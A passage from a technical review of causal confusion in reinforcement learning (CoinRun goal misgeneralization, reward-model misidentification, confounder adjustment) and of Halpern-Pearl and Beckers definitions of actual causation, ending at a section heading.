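Here P^π(s, a | Φ(s)) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a, given the representation. Q̃ is the average value of the other state-action pairs that share the representation, weighted by their frequency. The first bracket is small for common pairs and close to 1 for rare ones.

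Take an agent in the corridor that moves at random and represents only its position. At position 6 it has the key 83.2% of the time and moves right half the time, so "right, with the key" has a probability of 0.416. Its value is 1, and the average value of the alternatives works out at about 0.477. The advantage is then 0.584 × 0.523, or 0.305. As the policy improves, the figures at position 6 change as follows:

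| Probability of choosing the best action | Probability of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The action value of moving right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it. If action values are the scores, each of the agent's many visits with the key reinforces moving right at full strength, while the rare visits without it have no effect. If advantages are the scores, the visits with the key soon have almost no effect, and the rare visits without it strongly discourage moving right.

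Subtracting V would make no difference if the updates used exact averages, but training uses limited batches, and a batch may include no visits to position 6 without the key. Using the advantage shrinks the updates from the visits that are in the batch, which might otherwise overwrite what the network learned earlier about the key, but it can't replace the missing visits.

Suau trained PPO and an older policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on the three grid worlds, running each version ten times. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered worlds, while those trained on action values did poorly in the altered ones. Larger batches helped the action-value agents in Key2Door (the corridor task) and Diversion but made little difference in Frozen T-Maze.

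PPO failed in 2023 even though it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this to the way most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. If nearly all the advantages are close to zero, rescaling makes them large again. When Suau turned rescaling on, the agents did poorly in the altered worlds.

Suau also measured what the policies depended on, by flipping the key bit or the colour signal in the input and recording how much the action probabilities changed. After 100,000 training steps in Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on action values largely ignored the signal after leaving the start, while those trained on advantages used it throughout. But the advantage-trained agents had also kept taking varied paths, which would alone have kept the signal useful. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the varied paths from that of the reweighting.

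The proof requires estimating Q at least partly from the rewards of complete episodes, because a network that already ignored the key could not estimate Q separately for each state. Suau claims only that using advantages reduces the problem and draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

### Decorative features and the CoinRun coin

An agent's observations can also contain misleading correlations. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studied this by keeping a task's dynamics fixed and varying only the observations. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes each version of the task as combining the same useful features with decorative ones that differ between versions. An agent overfits if it learns to use the decorative features.

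A very small case shows how this can happen. Suppose the right action is always −s, where s is a single number, and the agent observes both s and a piece of scenery that moves with it, g·s. The value of g differs from level to level. A linear policy is

a = −(k₁·s + k₂·g·s)

In a training level with g = 1, the policy is perfect whenever k₁ + k₂ = 1. Gradient descent on the squared error, the usual way of training a network, changes both weights equally at every step, so their difference stays constant. Ignoring the scenery requires k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0. Training can reach that solution only if k₁ started exactly 1 above k₂, which has probability zero if the weights were drawn from a normal distribution. A policy that ends up with both weights at one half is perfect in training but does nothing in a new level with g = −1. Training on both levels would add the condition k₁ − k₂ = 1, leaving k₁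 = 1 and k₂ = 0 as the only solution.

Song and colleagues prove a related result for a one-step control problem with linear dynamics and a squared cost. If the weights start out normally distributed and are trained by gradient descent, the policy must perform worse on new observations than in training. They also run experiments with neural networks on standard simulated control tasks.

The best-known demonstration with a neural network uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin placed at random. The agents often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the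 level.

The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for touching the coin. But each time the agent earned the reward in training, it had also just reached the end of the level. Whether touching the coin or reaching the end produced the reward is a question of actual causation, and the training data alone were not enough to answer it.

Many of the coins in the test levels lay on the agent's way to the right, so an agent could collect them without aiming for them. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues counted how often an agent would have run into an invisible coin. Agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so they were not ignoring it completely.

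In a later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava, since the trained agent moved right past coins without seeking them out. With the paper's own method, ACE, the agent kept learning in the test levels without receiving rewards there, and it learned to go for the coin.

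Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common when they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also coped with coins elsewhere. Even this limited variation meant that the training data no longer fitted the rule "go to the end".

### Reward models

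A learned reward model can also depend on the wrong feature. Some goals are hard to express as a formula, so developers show people pairs of recorded episodes and ask which they prefer. They then train a network, called a reward model, to give the preferred episode a higher score. Suppose people prefer episodes in which a robot pours a drink without spilling it, and the robot happens to move more slowly in those episodes than in the rejected ones. A model that rewards slowness would fit all of these preferences, and a policy trained on it might learn to stand still.

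In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) found reward models that made very few errors on held-out comparisons but produced poor policies. Irrelevant features in the input made the problem worse, as did mistakes in the stated preferences and missing information about the state.

Training a policy on such a reward model amplifies the model's errors, because the policy moves towards states the model scores highly, including some unlike any that people compared. In those states, the predicted reward can be high while the true reward is low. Collecting more data with the policy doesn't correct this unless somebody also provides new judgements, because the same faulty model scores the new episodes.

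### Changing the data

Replay buffers, random actions and scattered coins all helped because they gave the agent cases in which the misleading factor and the relevant one did not occur together. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, made finding such cases the aim of exploration. They found that many algorithms, including some with proven guarantees of efficient learning, became causally confused when they explored too little. They proposed exploring in a way that tests competing hypotheses about the environment's causal structure, and reported less confusion in a range of grid worlds.

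Random actions can be slow to produce informative cases, so it helps to seek them deliberately. In the corridor, an agent could find out whether the key matters by walking to the door once without it. But such a test may be costly or dangerous outside a simulator, and Suau and colleagues point out that too much noise can change which policy is best. An agent that sometimes stumbles at random should keep further from a cliff edge than one that never does. In a simulator, designers can vary the environment instead of the agent's behaviour.

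In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't explore. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tested whether choosing the training examples more carefully would reduce causal confusion. They built datasets in which a misleading correlation held most of the time. Picking examples at random reduced the confusion as training went on, but active sampling, which picks the examples expected to be most informative, reduced it much more efficiently.

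If one recording in a hundred breaks the correlation, a random batch of 100 contains one such recording on average, while a method that recognises these recordings could fill the batch with them. If no recording breaks the correlation, the method has nothing to select. None of the CoinRun agent's training levels broke the correlation, so only new levels could have helped.

### Hidden confounders

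The coach's mistake in the hockey example had a different source from the CoinRun agent's. The coach couldn't see the player's health, whereas the coin and the wall were both on the screen. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the effect of a hidden confounder u on the expected reward R as the difference between

E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

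and

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

In the coach example, u is the player's health. A healthy player who shoots from near the goal scores half the time, and an injured one never does. In the records, every player who shot was healthy, so the first formula gives ½ × 1 + 0 × 0 = ½. Among all players near the goal, only half are healthy, so the second formula gives ½ × ½ + 0 × ½ = ¼.

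Correcting for a hidden confounder means estimating it or finding observed variables that can stand in for it. When a factor is visible but irrelevant, the agent has to learn not to use it. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues test the two problems in separate environments and with separate algorithms. For visible factors, they add spurious features to CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and report that their algorithm CausalPPO removes 99.8–100% of the resulting performance gap. But CausalPPO is built to ignore the spurious features, which assumes there is some way to identify them beforehand.

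Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, address hidden confounders with DoSAC, a modified version of the standard algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC). They assume that a hidden variable influences both the previous action and the current one. Since the previous action helped produce the current state, the state and the current action are then correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with the policy. To remove this correlation they use backdoor adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference that averages over other variables, in this case the previous state s′ and action a′:

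π(a | do(s)) = Σ P(a | s, s′, a′) · P(s′, a′)

The weights P(s′, a′) should be the overall frequencies of past states and actions, regardless of the current state. However, when DoSAC chooses an action, it draws s′ and a′ from a network that predicts them from the current state. If its networks were exact, averaging with these predicted weights would give P(a | s), the unadjusted policy.

In the experiments, the "confounder" was random noise added to each action before it reached the environment, which is more like a faulty motor than a common cause of two variables. When trained with the noise and tested without it, DoSAC averaged 2,252.3 on the simulated robot task Ant, and SAC averaged 1,553.0. On Humanoid, DoSAC averaged 2,361.1 and SAC averaged 1,078.9. Both did far worse when the noise was also present in testing, with DoSAC at 45.4 on Ant and SAC at 39.2.

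Vo and colleagues prove that DoSAC's objective is identical to SAC's when there is no hidden confounder. Yet when they trained and tested both without added noise, DoSAC scored 3,629.7 on Humanoid and SAC scored 2,284.9. Removing confounding can't explain that difference, so some of DoSAC's advantage in the other tests probably also has another source, perhaps its additional network.

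## How definitions of actual cause attribute an outcome to events

In CoinRun, the agent touched the coin and reached the end of the level at almost the same moment, but anyone who knows the rules can tell that touching the coin earned the reward. If the agent had reached the end without touching the coin, it would have received nothing. This reasoning is the but-for test, which courts also use: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) explains that most modern definitions of actual cause rest on counterfactuals of this kind and go back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 work.

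In a structural causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if both happened and setting X to some other value would have changed Y.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw is just as accurate, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers hadn't.

Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws, BT be 1 if Billy throws, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The obvious equation is

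BS = ST ∨ BT

where ∨ means "or". (Below, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".) Both children throw, so all three variables are 1. Setting ST to 0 leaves BS at 1 because of Billy, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, although it is plainly what broke the bottle.

Philosophers call this preemption, in which one event produces the outcome and thereby stops a backup from producing it. In overdetermination, two events both contribute and either alone would have been enough. Halpern's example is a forest that burns down after lightning strikes it and an arsonist drops a match in it. The but-for test fails there too, for both the lightning and the match.

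The equation for the fire has the same form as the one for the bottle, so no definition could use that equation alone to tell Suzy's part from Billy's. Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact:

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

The second equation builds in the assumption that Suzy's rock arrives first. Halpern notes that the exogenous variables could determine the order instead, or that the model could have a separate variable for the bottle at each moment, without essentially changing the analysis.

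### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern's 2015 definition has three conditions. Let X stand for one or more variables, x for their actual values, and φ for the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ, in a given model and with given values of the exogenous variables, if:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: there is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that φ would not have happened if X had been set to x′ while W was held at w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
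- AC3: no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

W is the witness set. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is an actual cause. AC3 requires that a cause contain no unnecessary events. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

For the bottle, the relevant calculations are as follows. Each column is solved from top to bottom:

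| Variable | What happened | Suzy doesn't throw | Suzy doesn't throw, BH held at 0 | Billy doesn't throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SH | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, so AC1 holds. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle and shattered it anyway. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit, so BH, the variable for whether it hits, can be included in the witness set and held at 0. With BH held at 0, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, which satisfies AC2. AC3 holds because the candidate cause is a single variable, so Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the bottle shattering.

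AC1 also holds for Billy's throw, but removing his throw changes no other variable. Holding any of those variables at their actual values therefore makes no difference, so no witness set can satisfy AC2. Removing both throws would save the bottle, but AC3 rules out the pair as a cause because Suzy's throw already meets the conditions without Billy's.

The case that establishes Suzy's throw as a cause is odd, because in it Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. Holding BH at 0 overrides its equation, as any intervention does. This blocks the backup route, which played no part in what happened, so we can check whether the outcome depended on Suzy's throw through the route that produced it.

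In the overdetermined fire, either the lightning or the match would have been enough, so only changing both prevents the fire, and the actual cause is the pair, "lightning and match". Halpern calls each member part of a cause, and remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under his definition. The definition distinguishes this fire from one that needed both the lightning and the match, where each is a but-for cause and so a cause by itself.

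### The versions of 2001 and 2005

The first Halpern-Pearl definition, in *Causes and Explanations*, allowed more counterfactuals, because one could test a cause while setting other variables to values they did not actually have. For example, if two arsonists each dropped a match and either match was enough to start the fire, one could imagine that the second arsonist had dropped none. The fire would then depend on the first match. The same test works for the second match, so each was a cause by itself.

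This freedom needed a limit, because if we imagine that Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle's shattering would depend on Billy's throw. The 2001 definition required the outcome to still occur under the imagined changes when the candidate cause kept its actual value, even if any of the remaining variables were reset to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and BH is reset to its actual value of 0.

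Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in 2003 that the safeguard did not catch. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots a gun of his own. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. With D for the prisoner's death, the equation is

D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

and the values are A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. Now imagine that B had shot and C hadn't. The death then depends on A, so loading a gun that nobody fired was a cause of death under the 2001 definition. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, describes the original constraints on these imagined changes as too liberal.

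The 2005 version added that the outcome must also occur if only some of the imagined changes are made. If C doesn't shoot and B is left as he was, the prisoner lives, so loading the gun is no longer a cause. Other counterexamples followed, including one by Brad Weslake in which a lamp lights when at least two of three switches are in the same position. Each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1. The first is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on, and the first switch seems irrelevant. But the 2005 version counts the first switch as a cause, because the lamp would have depended on it if the second switch had been at 1.

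The 2015 version avoids both mistakes without a separate safeguard by allowing variables in the witness set to be held only at their actual values. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under this version is also a cause under both older versions.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Researchers revised the earlier definitions in response to counterexamples. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, starts instead from an idea that Pearl endorsed in 2000, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of events sufficient for the outcome. However, "sufficient" and "necessary" can each mean several things in a causal model.

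X = x is weakly sufficient for Y = y if setting X to x produces Y = y when every other variable follows its own equation. Beckers defines one form of weak sufficiency that must hold for all values of the exogenous variables and another that must hold only for their actual values. X = x is directly sufficient for Y = y if setting X to x produces Y = y whatever values all the other variables are set to.

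Weak and direct sufficiency give different results on a simple chain. Suppose A = X and Y = A, with X = 1. Setting X to 1 makes A equal 1, which makes Y equal 1, so X = 1 is weakly sufficient for Y = 1. But if someone forces A to 0, then Y is 0 whatever X is, so X = 1 is not directly sufficient. Likewise, Suzy's throw is weakly sufficient for the bottle to shatter but not directly sufficient, because the bottle would not shatter if something stopped both rocks from hitting it.

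Necessity also has two readings. Beckers calls it contrastive if there is some alternative value x′ for which the set is no longer sufficient, and minimal if the set is no longer sufficient once X is left out. Combining these two readings with six kinds of sufficiency gives twelve definitions of actual cause. One of them, contrastive necessity with weak sufficiency under the actual exogenous values, is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition. The 2001 and 2005 versions are not equivalent to any of the twelve.

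This equivalence explains why the 2015 definition has no explicit sufficiency condition. Setting X and the witness set to the values they already have changes nothing, so the same outcome must occur. Weak sufficiency therefore always holds under the actual circumstances, and of the two conditions, the definition needs to test only necessity.

Beckers proves that if sufficiency must be direct, only a variable's parents can be its causes. He rejects direct sufficiency as a general account because it would mean that Suzy's throw didn't cause the bottle to shatter. His preferred definition uses strong sufficiency, which allows a chain in which each link is directly sufficient for the next.

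### The pusher, and why one step is simpler

In the discrete pusher example, the pusher is at 499, the obstacle is at 200 and the block ends at 501. AC1 holds because these are the observed values. AC2 holds with an empty witness set because, if the pusher were at 300 instead, the obstacle would stay at 200, the pusher would be too far away to push, and the block would end at 500. AC3 holds because the pusher's position is a single variable. The pusher's position is therefore an actual cause of the block ending at 501.

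The witness set was not needed, and this is typical of a single transition in a Markov decision process. The next value of each factor depends only on the current factors and the action, so every possible cause sits exactly one step back. Changing one current factor doesn't alter the others, because they already have their values. Holding them fixed is then the same as leaving them alone, and AC2 reduces to the condition that there is some x′ with

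f(x′, c) ≠ y

where f is the equation for the outcome, c is the actual values of all the other current factors and the action, and y is the observed outcome. For a single factor, this is the but-for test.

The simplification requires leaving the policy's equation out of the model. If it is included, a current factor can also influence the next state through the action. For example, if the model includes the confused policy that pushes only when the obstacle is at exactly 200, moving the obstacle to 700 would make the pusher wait, and the block would stay at 500. The witness set is useful here because it can hold the action at its actual value, which blocks this influence. Treating the action as given, as Pitis and colleagues do in their one-step model, has the same effect.

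Preemption rarely arises within a single step because it requires an intermediate event that stops the backup cause from producing the outcome. If steps are short, Suzy's rock reaches the bottle in one step and Billy's arrives in a later one. If a step is long enough to include both arrivals, the model is again BS = ST ∨ BT, and preemption looks like overdetermination. The 2015 definition then treats the two throws together as the cause, which makes Billy's throw part of it.

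An outcome can be overdetermined within a single step, and definitions that use different kinds of sufficiency can then disagree about its causes. Suppose two pushers shove a block at once and either would have moved it to the same place. Under the 2015 definition, each pusher's position is only part of a cause. Under the definition that uses direct sufficiency, each position is a cause by itself, because each is directly sufficient for the outcome. Beckers's preferred definition, which uses strong sufficiency, gives the same answer. He proves that strong and direct sufficiency identify the same causes when the only path from a variable to the outcome is a single arrow.

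The older approach is still used for problems with this one-step form. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) applies it to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. In the example, four inputs have the values 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the classifier outputs 0. Changing the first input changes the output. Changing the second does not, and neither does changing the third and fourth together, but changing the second, third and fourth together does. Bertossi counts the second input as a cause and gives it a responsibility of 1/(1 + 2), or one third, assuming that two is the smallest number of other changes it needs. The 2015 definition doesn't allow those two changes as background when testing the second input alone. Under that definition, the second input can be a cause only as part of a group whose values all change together.

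### Outcomes traced over many steps

An agent rewarded at the end of an episode may need to know which of its earlier actions caused the reward. Preemption becomes common in this setting, so the witness set matters again.

Suppose Suzy's rock arrives in step 1 and Billy's in step 2. Let K₁ and K₂ be 1 if the bottle is broken after each step, and let H₂ be 1 if Billy's rock hits an intact bottle in step 2:

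K₁ = ST

H₂ = BT ∧ ¬K₁

K₂ = K₁ ∨ H₂

Suzy's throw passes the but-for test if the outcome is "broken after step 1", but fails it if the outcome is "broken after step 2", because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle by then anyway. Her throw counts as a cause of the second outcome if H₂ is held at its actual value of 0.

This works only because H₂ is in the model. A state that recorded the rocks' flights and whether the bottle was broken, but not the hits, would give K₂ = K₁ ∨ BT. No variable in that model can be held at its actual value to block Billy's rock, so the cause of K₂ = 1 is again the pair of throws. Adding time steps is therefore not enough to handle preemption; the model also needs variables that show which process ran to completion.

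Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on how the outcome is described. In an example from Halpern and Pearl's 2005 paper, which Beckers discusses, heavy rain in April keeps a forest too wet to burn during electrical storms in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May. The rain was a cause of the forest burning in June, but not of it burning at all. Similarly, an action that delays a reward can be a cause of the reward arriving at step 40 without being a cause of it arriving at all.

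Actual causation isn't always transitive, so finding the causes of each transition separately and linking them into a chain can identify false causes. In an example by Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. Beckers models the track as one variable with three values: left, right, and neither, in case the train breaks down. Flipping the switch caused the train to be on the right-hand track, and being on that track caused it to arrive, because it would not have arrived if it had been on neither track. But flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. An agent that linked one-step causes in this way could credit an early turn for a success that would have followed from either turn.

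Even this verdict depends on how the modeller divides the state into variables. If "on the left track" and "on the right track" are separate variables, the modeller can hold the first at its actual value of 0 while setting the switch back to its unflipped position. The train is then on neither track and doesn't arrive, so the flip counts as a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions. Halpern responds that this case is too abnormal to count, because the train isn't on the left track even though the switch points left.

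### Testing definitions against intuitions

In most of these arguments, somebody describes a case, reports what people would say about it, and rejects any definition that conflicts with that judgment. Beckers doubts that this method can ever produce agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is right, and that the best he can hope for is to show that it is useful.

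Beckers quotes an objection from Rosenberg and Glymour's 2018 review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*. In their example, a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Any one shot would have killed the victim. If D is the leader's action, X a follower's action and Y the death, the equations are X = D and Y = X ∨ D. If the leader hadn't acted, nobody would have, so his action is a but-for cause. If only the follower had held back, the leader's shot would still have killed the victim, and no choice of witness set changes that. Under Halpern's definition, the leader's action is therefore the only cause of the death. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result" and argue that a theory that yields it should be rejected unless some plausible general principle separates responsibility from causation.

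Halpern had already separated cause from blame in a 2015 paper, using another case. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, a second dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under his definition, only the first company is a cause. He notes that courts would usually want to hold the second company liable too, and suggests a separate measure of blame that accounts for what the company knew about how much others might dump. A similar measure might assign blame to the gang's followers, though a critic could object that a jury wants to know who killed the victim.

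Another solution is to change the model. Halpern shows that in the overdetermined fire, adding variables for "lightning alone", "match alone" and "both together" turns each part of the cause into a full cause. With "match alone" held at its actual value of 0, removing the lightning prevents the fire. Similarly, in the gang example, the death depends on the follower once a variable for "killed by the leader alone" is added and held at 0. Halpern regards this sensitivity to the choice of variables as a virtue, because a modeller who includes such variables presumably cares how the outcome came about. But a modeller can often choose variables that produce the intuitive verdict, and agreement obtained this way is weak evidence for the definition.

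Beckers proposes testing whether a definition's verdicts stay consistent when a case changes slightly, which relies less on any single intuition. In a variant of the prisoner case, C shoots exactly when B doesn't. As before, A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire it, and C kills the prisoner. Yet loading the gun is now part of a cause under the 2015 definition. If A hadn't loaded it and B had pulled the trigger, C wouldn't have shot and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him. Under Beckers's definition, loading the gun is a cause only if B fires it, regardless of how the two gunmen's decisions are related.

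Beckers still relies on examples to choose among his twelve definitions, and it can be hard to compute which events in an example a definition counts as causes. In one example, five ranchers vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first differs, the first rancher's choice wins. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three against, so they go. Beckers says that only the first two votes are causes under his definition, whereas under Halpern's every vote is a cause or part of one.

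His definition, however, appears to count the votes against the round-up as causes too. The first rancher's vote for the round-up and the last three votes against it together guarantee the result, however the second rancher votes. If he votes for it, the first two agree, and if he votes against it, the first rancher differs from the other four. But if the third rancher had voted for the round-up, those four votes would no longer guarantee it, because the second rancher could have given the other side a majority. The third rancher's vote is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, as the definition requires.

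Some of these disputes do not arise within a single transition. The gang case and the altered prisoner case both depend on one candidate cause controlling another, and current state factors cannot control each other because their values are given. The result can still depend on which alternative values are allowed. Under the two older definitions, whether the second company helped kill the fish depends on whether the first could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, even though it did not. The 2015 definition removes that dependence by keeping the first company's amount fixed. But it still lets the candidate cause take any value in its range, however unlikely, so the distant obstacle counts as a cause of the block ending at 501.

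## Why the definitions name too many causes, and how normality restricts them

Under the 2015 definition, a factor can qualify as a cause if just one other value would have changed the outcome. The pusher has 1,000 positions that would have changed it and the distant obstacle has only one, but the definition does not distinguish between them.

AC1 and AC3 hold for the obstacle as they did for the pusher. AC2 also holds, with an empty witness set, because an obstacle at 501 would have kept the block at 500. The obstacle's position is therefore by itself an actual cause of the block ending at 501. Chuck and colleagues reach the same result and note that it applies in every state where the pusher moves the block.

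This is over-inclusion, and it gets worse as the environment contains more objects. Suppose fifty objects lie along the line, none of them at 501, where any one of them would stop the block. Each passes the same test, so the block's movement has fifty-one causes, and an agent can't use this list to learn what it can ignore.

### Why stricter sufficiency does not help

The pusher's position is not directly sufficient in Beckers's sense, which would require the block to end at 501 wherever the obstacle stood. Only the two positions together guarantee that the block ends at 501, and the obstacle's position is a necessary part of that pair because moving the obstacle from 200 to 501 removes the guarantee. Requiring direct sufficiency therefore makes the obstacle harder to leave out, since a single obstacle position that prevents the block from ending at 501 shows that the pusher's position is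 not sufficient alone.

In another of Chuck and colleagues' examples, a rocket launches if either of its two thrusters fires, unless a bird is at position 500, where it knocks out the wiring. The bird has 1,001 possible positions. Both thrusters fire, the bird is at 200, and the rocket launches. The rocket would not have launched with the bird at 500, so the bird's position passes the but-for test and is an actual cause. Neither thruster passes, because the other would have been enough. Under the 2015 definition, each thruster is therefore only part of a cause, while the bird's position is a cause by itself, even though the bird did not interfere with the launch.

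Ignoring distant objects would not fix the problem in Chuck and colleagues' third example, which has no distances. A chatbot repeats whatever number from 1 to 1,000 its user enters. An engineer can take any of 1,000 actions, but only action 500 has any effect. It crashes the chatbot, which then outputs 0. The user enters 500, the engineer takes action 200, and the chatbot outputs 500. The engineer's action is an actual cause of this output, because action 500 would have changed it. The numbers are only labels, so action 499 is no closer to crashing the chatbot than action 1.

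Chuck and colleagues argue that if the output is offensive, the definition suggests that the engineer is solely responsible. They add that a reinforcement learning agent in the engineer's place would always crash the chatbot if there was any chance of offence. The claim of sole responsibility goes too far, because the user's input also passes the but-for test. However, the definition does not rank the two causes, although most people would.

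### The Queen of England's watering can

The engineer contributed to the output only by not preventing it. Philosophers illustrate the problem with such omissions using the example of the Queen of England. Somebody neglects to water their flowers, and the flowers wither. If the Queen had watered them, they would have lived, so her failure to water them passes the but-for test, as does everybody else's. Chuck and colleagues regard the distant obstacle as the same kind of case.

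Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss a version with a neighbour. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if the flowers die. The equation is

D = H × (1 − W)

The weather is hot, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. Philosophers agree on the equation for this case but disagree about whether the neighbour's omission caused the deaths. Some think omissions are never causes, some think they are causes just as actions are, and some think they are causes of a lesser kind. Others think it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

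### Accepting all the causes

One can also accept the long list of causes. John Stuart Mill thought the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that together produced it, and that we have no right to call just one of them the cause. David Lewis said he had nothing to say about the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people single out one cause. Ned Hall argued that a complete inventory of a forest fire's causes must include the oxygen in the air. On this view, the Queen is a cause of the flowers' death, and we leave her out only because mentioning her would rarely help anyone.

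The position is consistent, and Chuck and colleagues themselves call the verdict on the obstacle technically correct. But a learner that needs a short list of causes would then need a separate rule for choosing them, and calling the selection "practical" does not provide that rule.

Halpern and Hitchcock also argue that the equations alone leave something out, because two cases can have the same equations and seem to have different causes. In their example, an assassin has poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim survives. Let N be 1 if the assassin holds back, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V be 1 if the victim survives. Then

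V = N ∨ B

The equation has the same form as the one for the overdetermined forest fire. The antidote therefore has the same causal status as the match under both the 2005 definition, which Halpern and Hitchcock use, and the 2015 definition. Yet most people would say that the match helped cause the fire but the antidote did not save anyone.

### Ordering worlds by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to add an ordering of worlds to the causal model. A world is an assignment of a value to every variable in the model, such as "pusher at 499, obstacle at 200, block at 501". They write s ⪰ s′ when world s is at least as normal as world s′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. Two worlds may be incomparable, meaning neither is at least as normal as the other. Halpern's 2008 ranking did not allow incomparable worlds.

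Halpern and Hitchcock call the alternative world used to satisfy AC2 a witness, and they count it only if it is at least as normal as the actual world:

s(X ← x′, W ← w) ⪰ s(actual)

They relate this rule to a 1986 observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. When people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones. The ordering does not affect what would happen in each world, because the equations still determine that.

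Halpern and Hitchcock build the ordering from the typical values of individual variables. If some variables have more typical values in world s than in world s′, and none have less typical values, s is more normal. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. Halpern and Hitchcock also assume that variables typically obey their equations.

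In the bodyguard example, suppose poison and antidote are both atypical in coffee. The actual world has antidote and no poison, while the witness has poison and no antidote. The two worlds are incomparable in normality, so the witness does not count, and the antidote is no longer a cause of the victim's survival.

The ordering also grades causes. A cause may have several witnesses, and its grade depends on the most normal one, which Halpern and Hitchcock call its best witness. The more normal a candidate's best witness is compared with those of other candidates, the more willing people should be to call that candidate a cause.

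For the flowers, the witness for the weather is a cool day without watering, and the witness for the neighbour is a hot day with watering. Halpern and Hitchcock show that each view of omissions corresponds to a way of ordering these two worlds and the actual one:

| View of omissions | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Never causes | The cool day is more normal than the actual world, which is more normal than the watered one |
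| Causes of a lesser kind | The cool day is more normal than the watered world, which is at least as normal as the actual one |
| Causes like any other | The cool day and the watered world are about equally normal, and both are at least as normal as the actual world |
| Causes if somebody should have acted | The watered world is at least as normal as the actual one only if the neighbour was supposed to water |

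On the last view, a neighbour who promised to water the flowers is a cause of their death and the Queen is not. But the framework can represent all four views, so we can't use it to decide which one is right. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this and leave it to others to establish which considerations affect the ordering and which ones should.

### The obstacle far away and in the way

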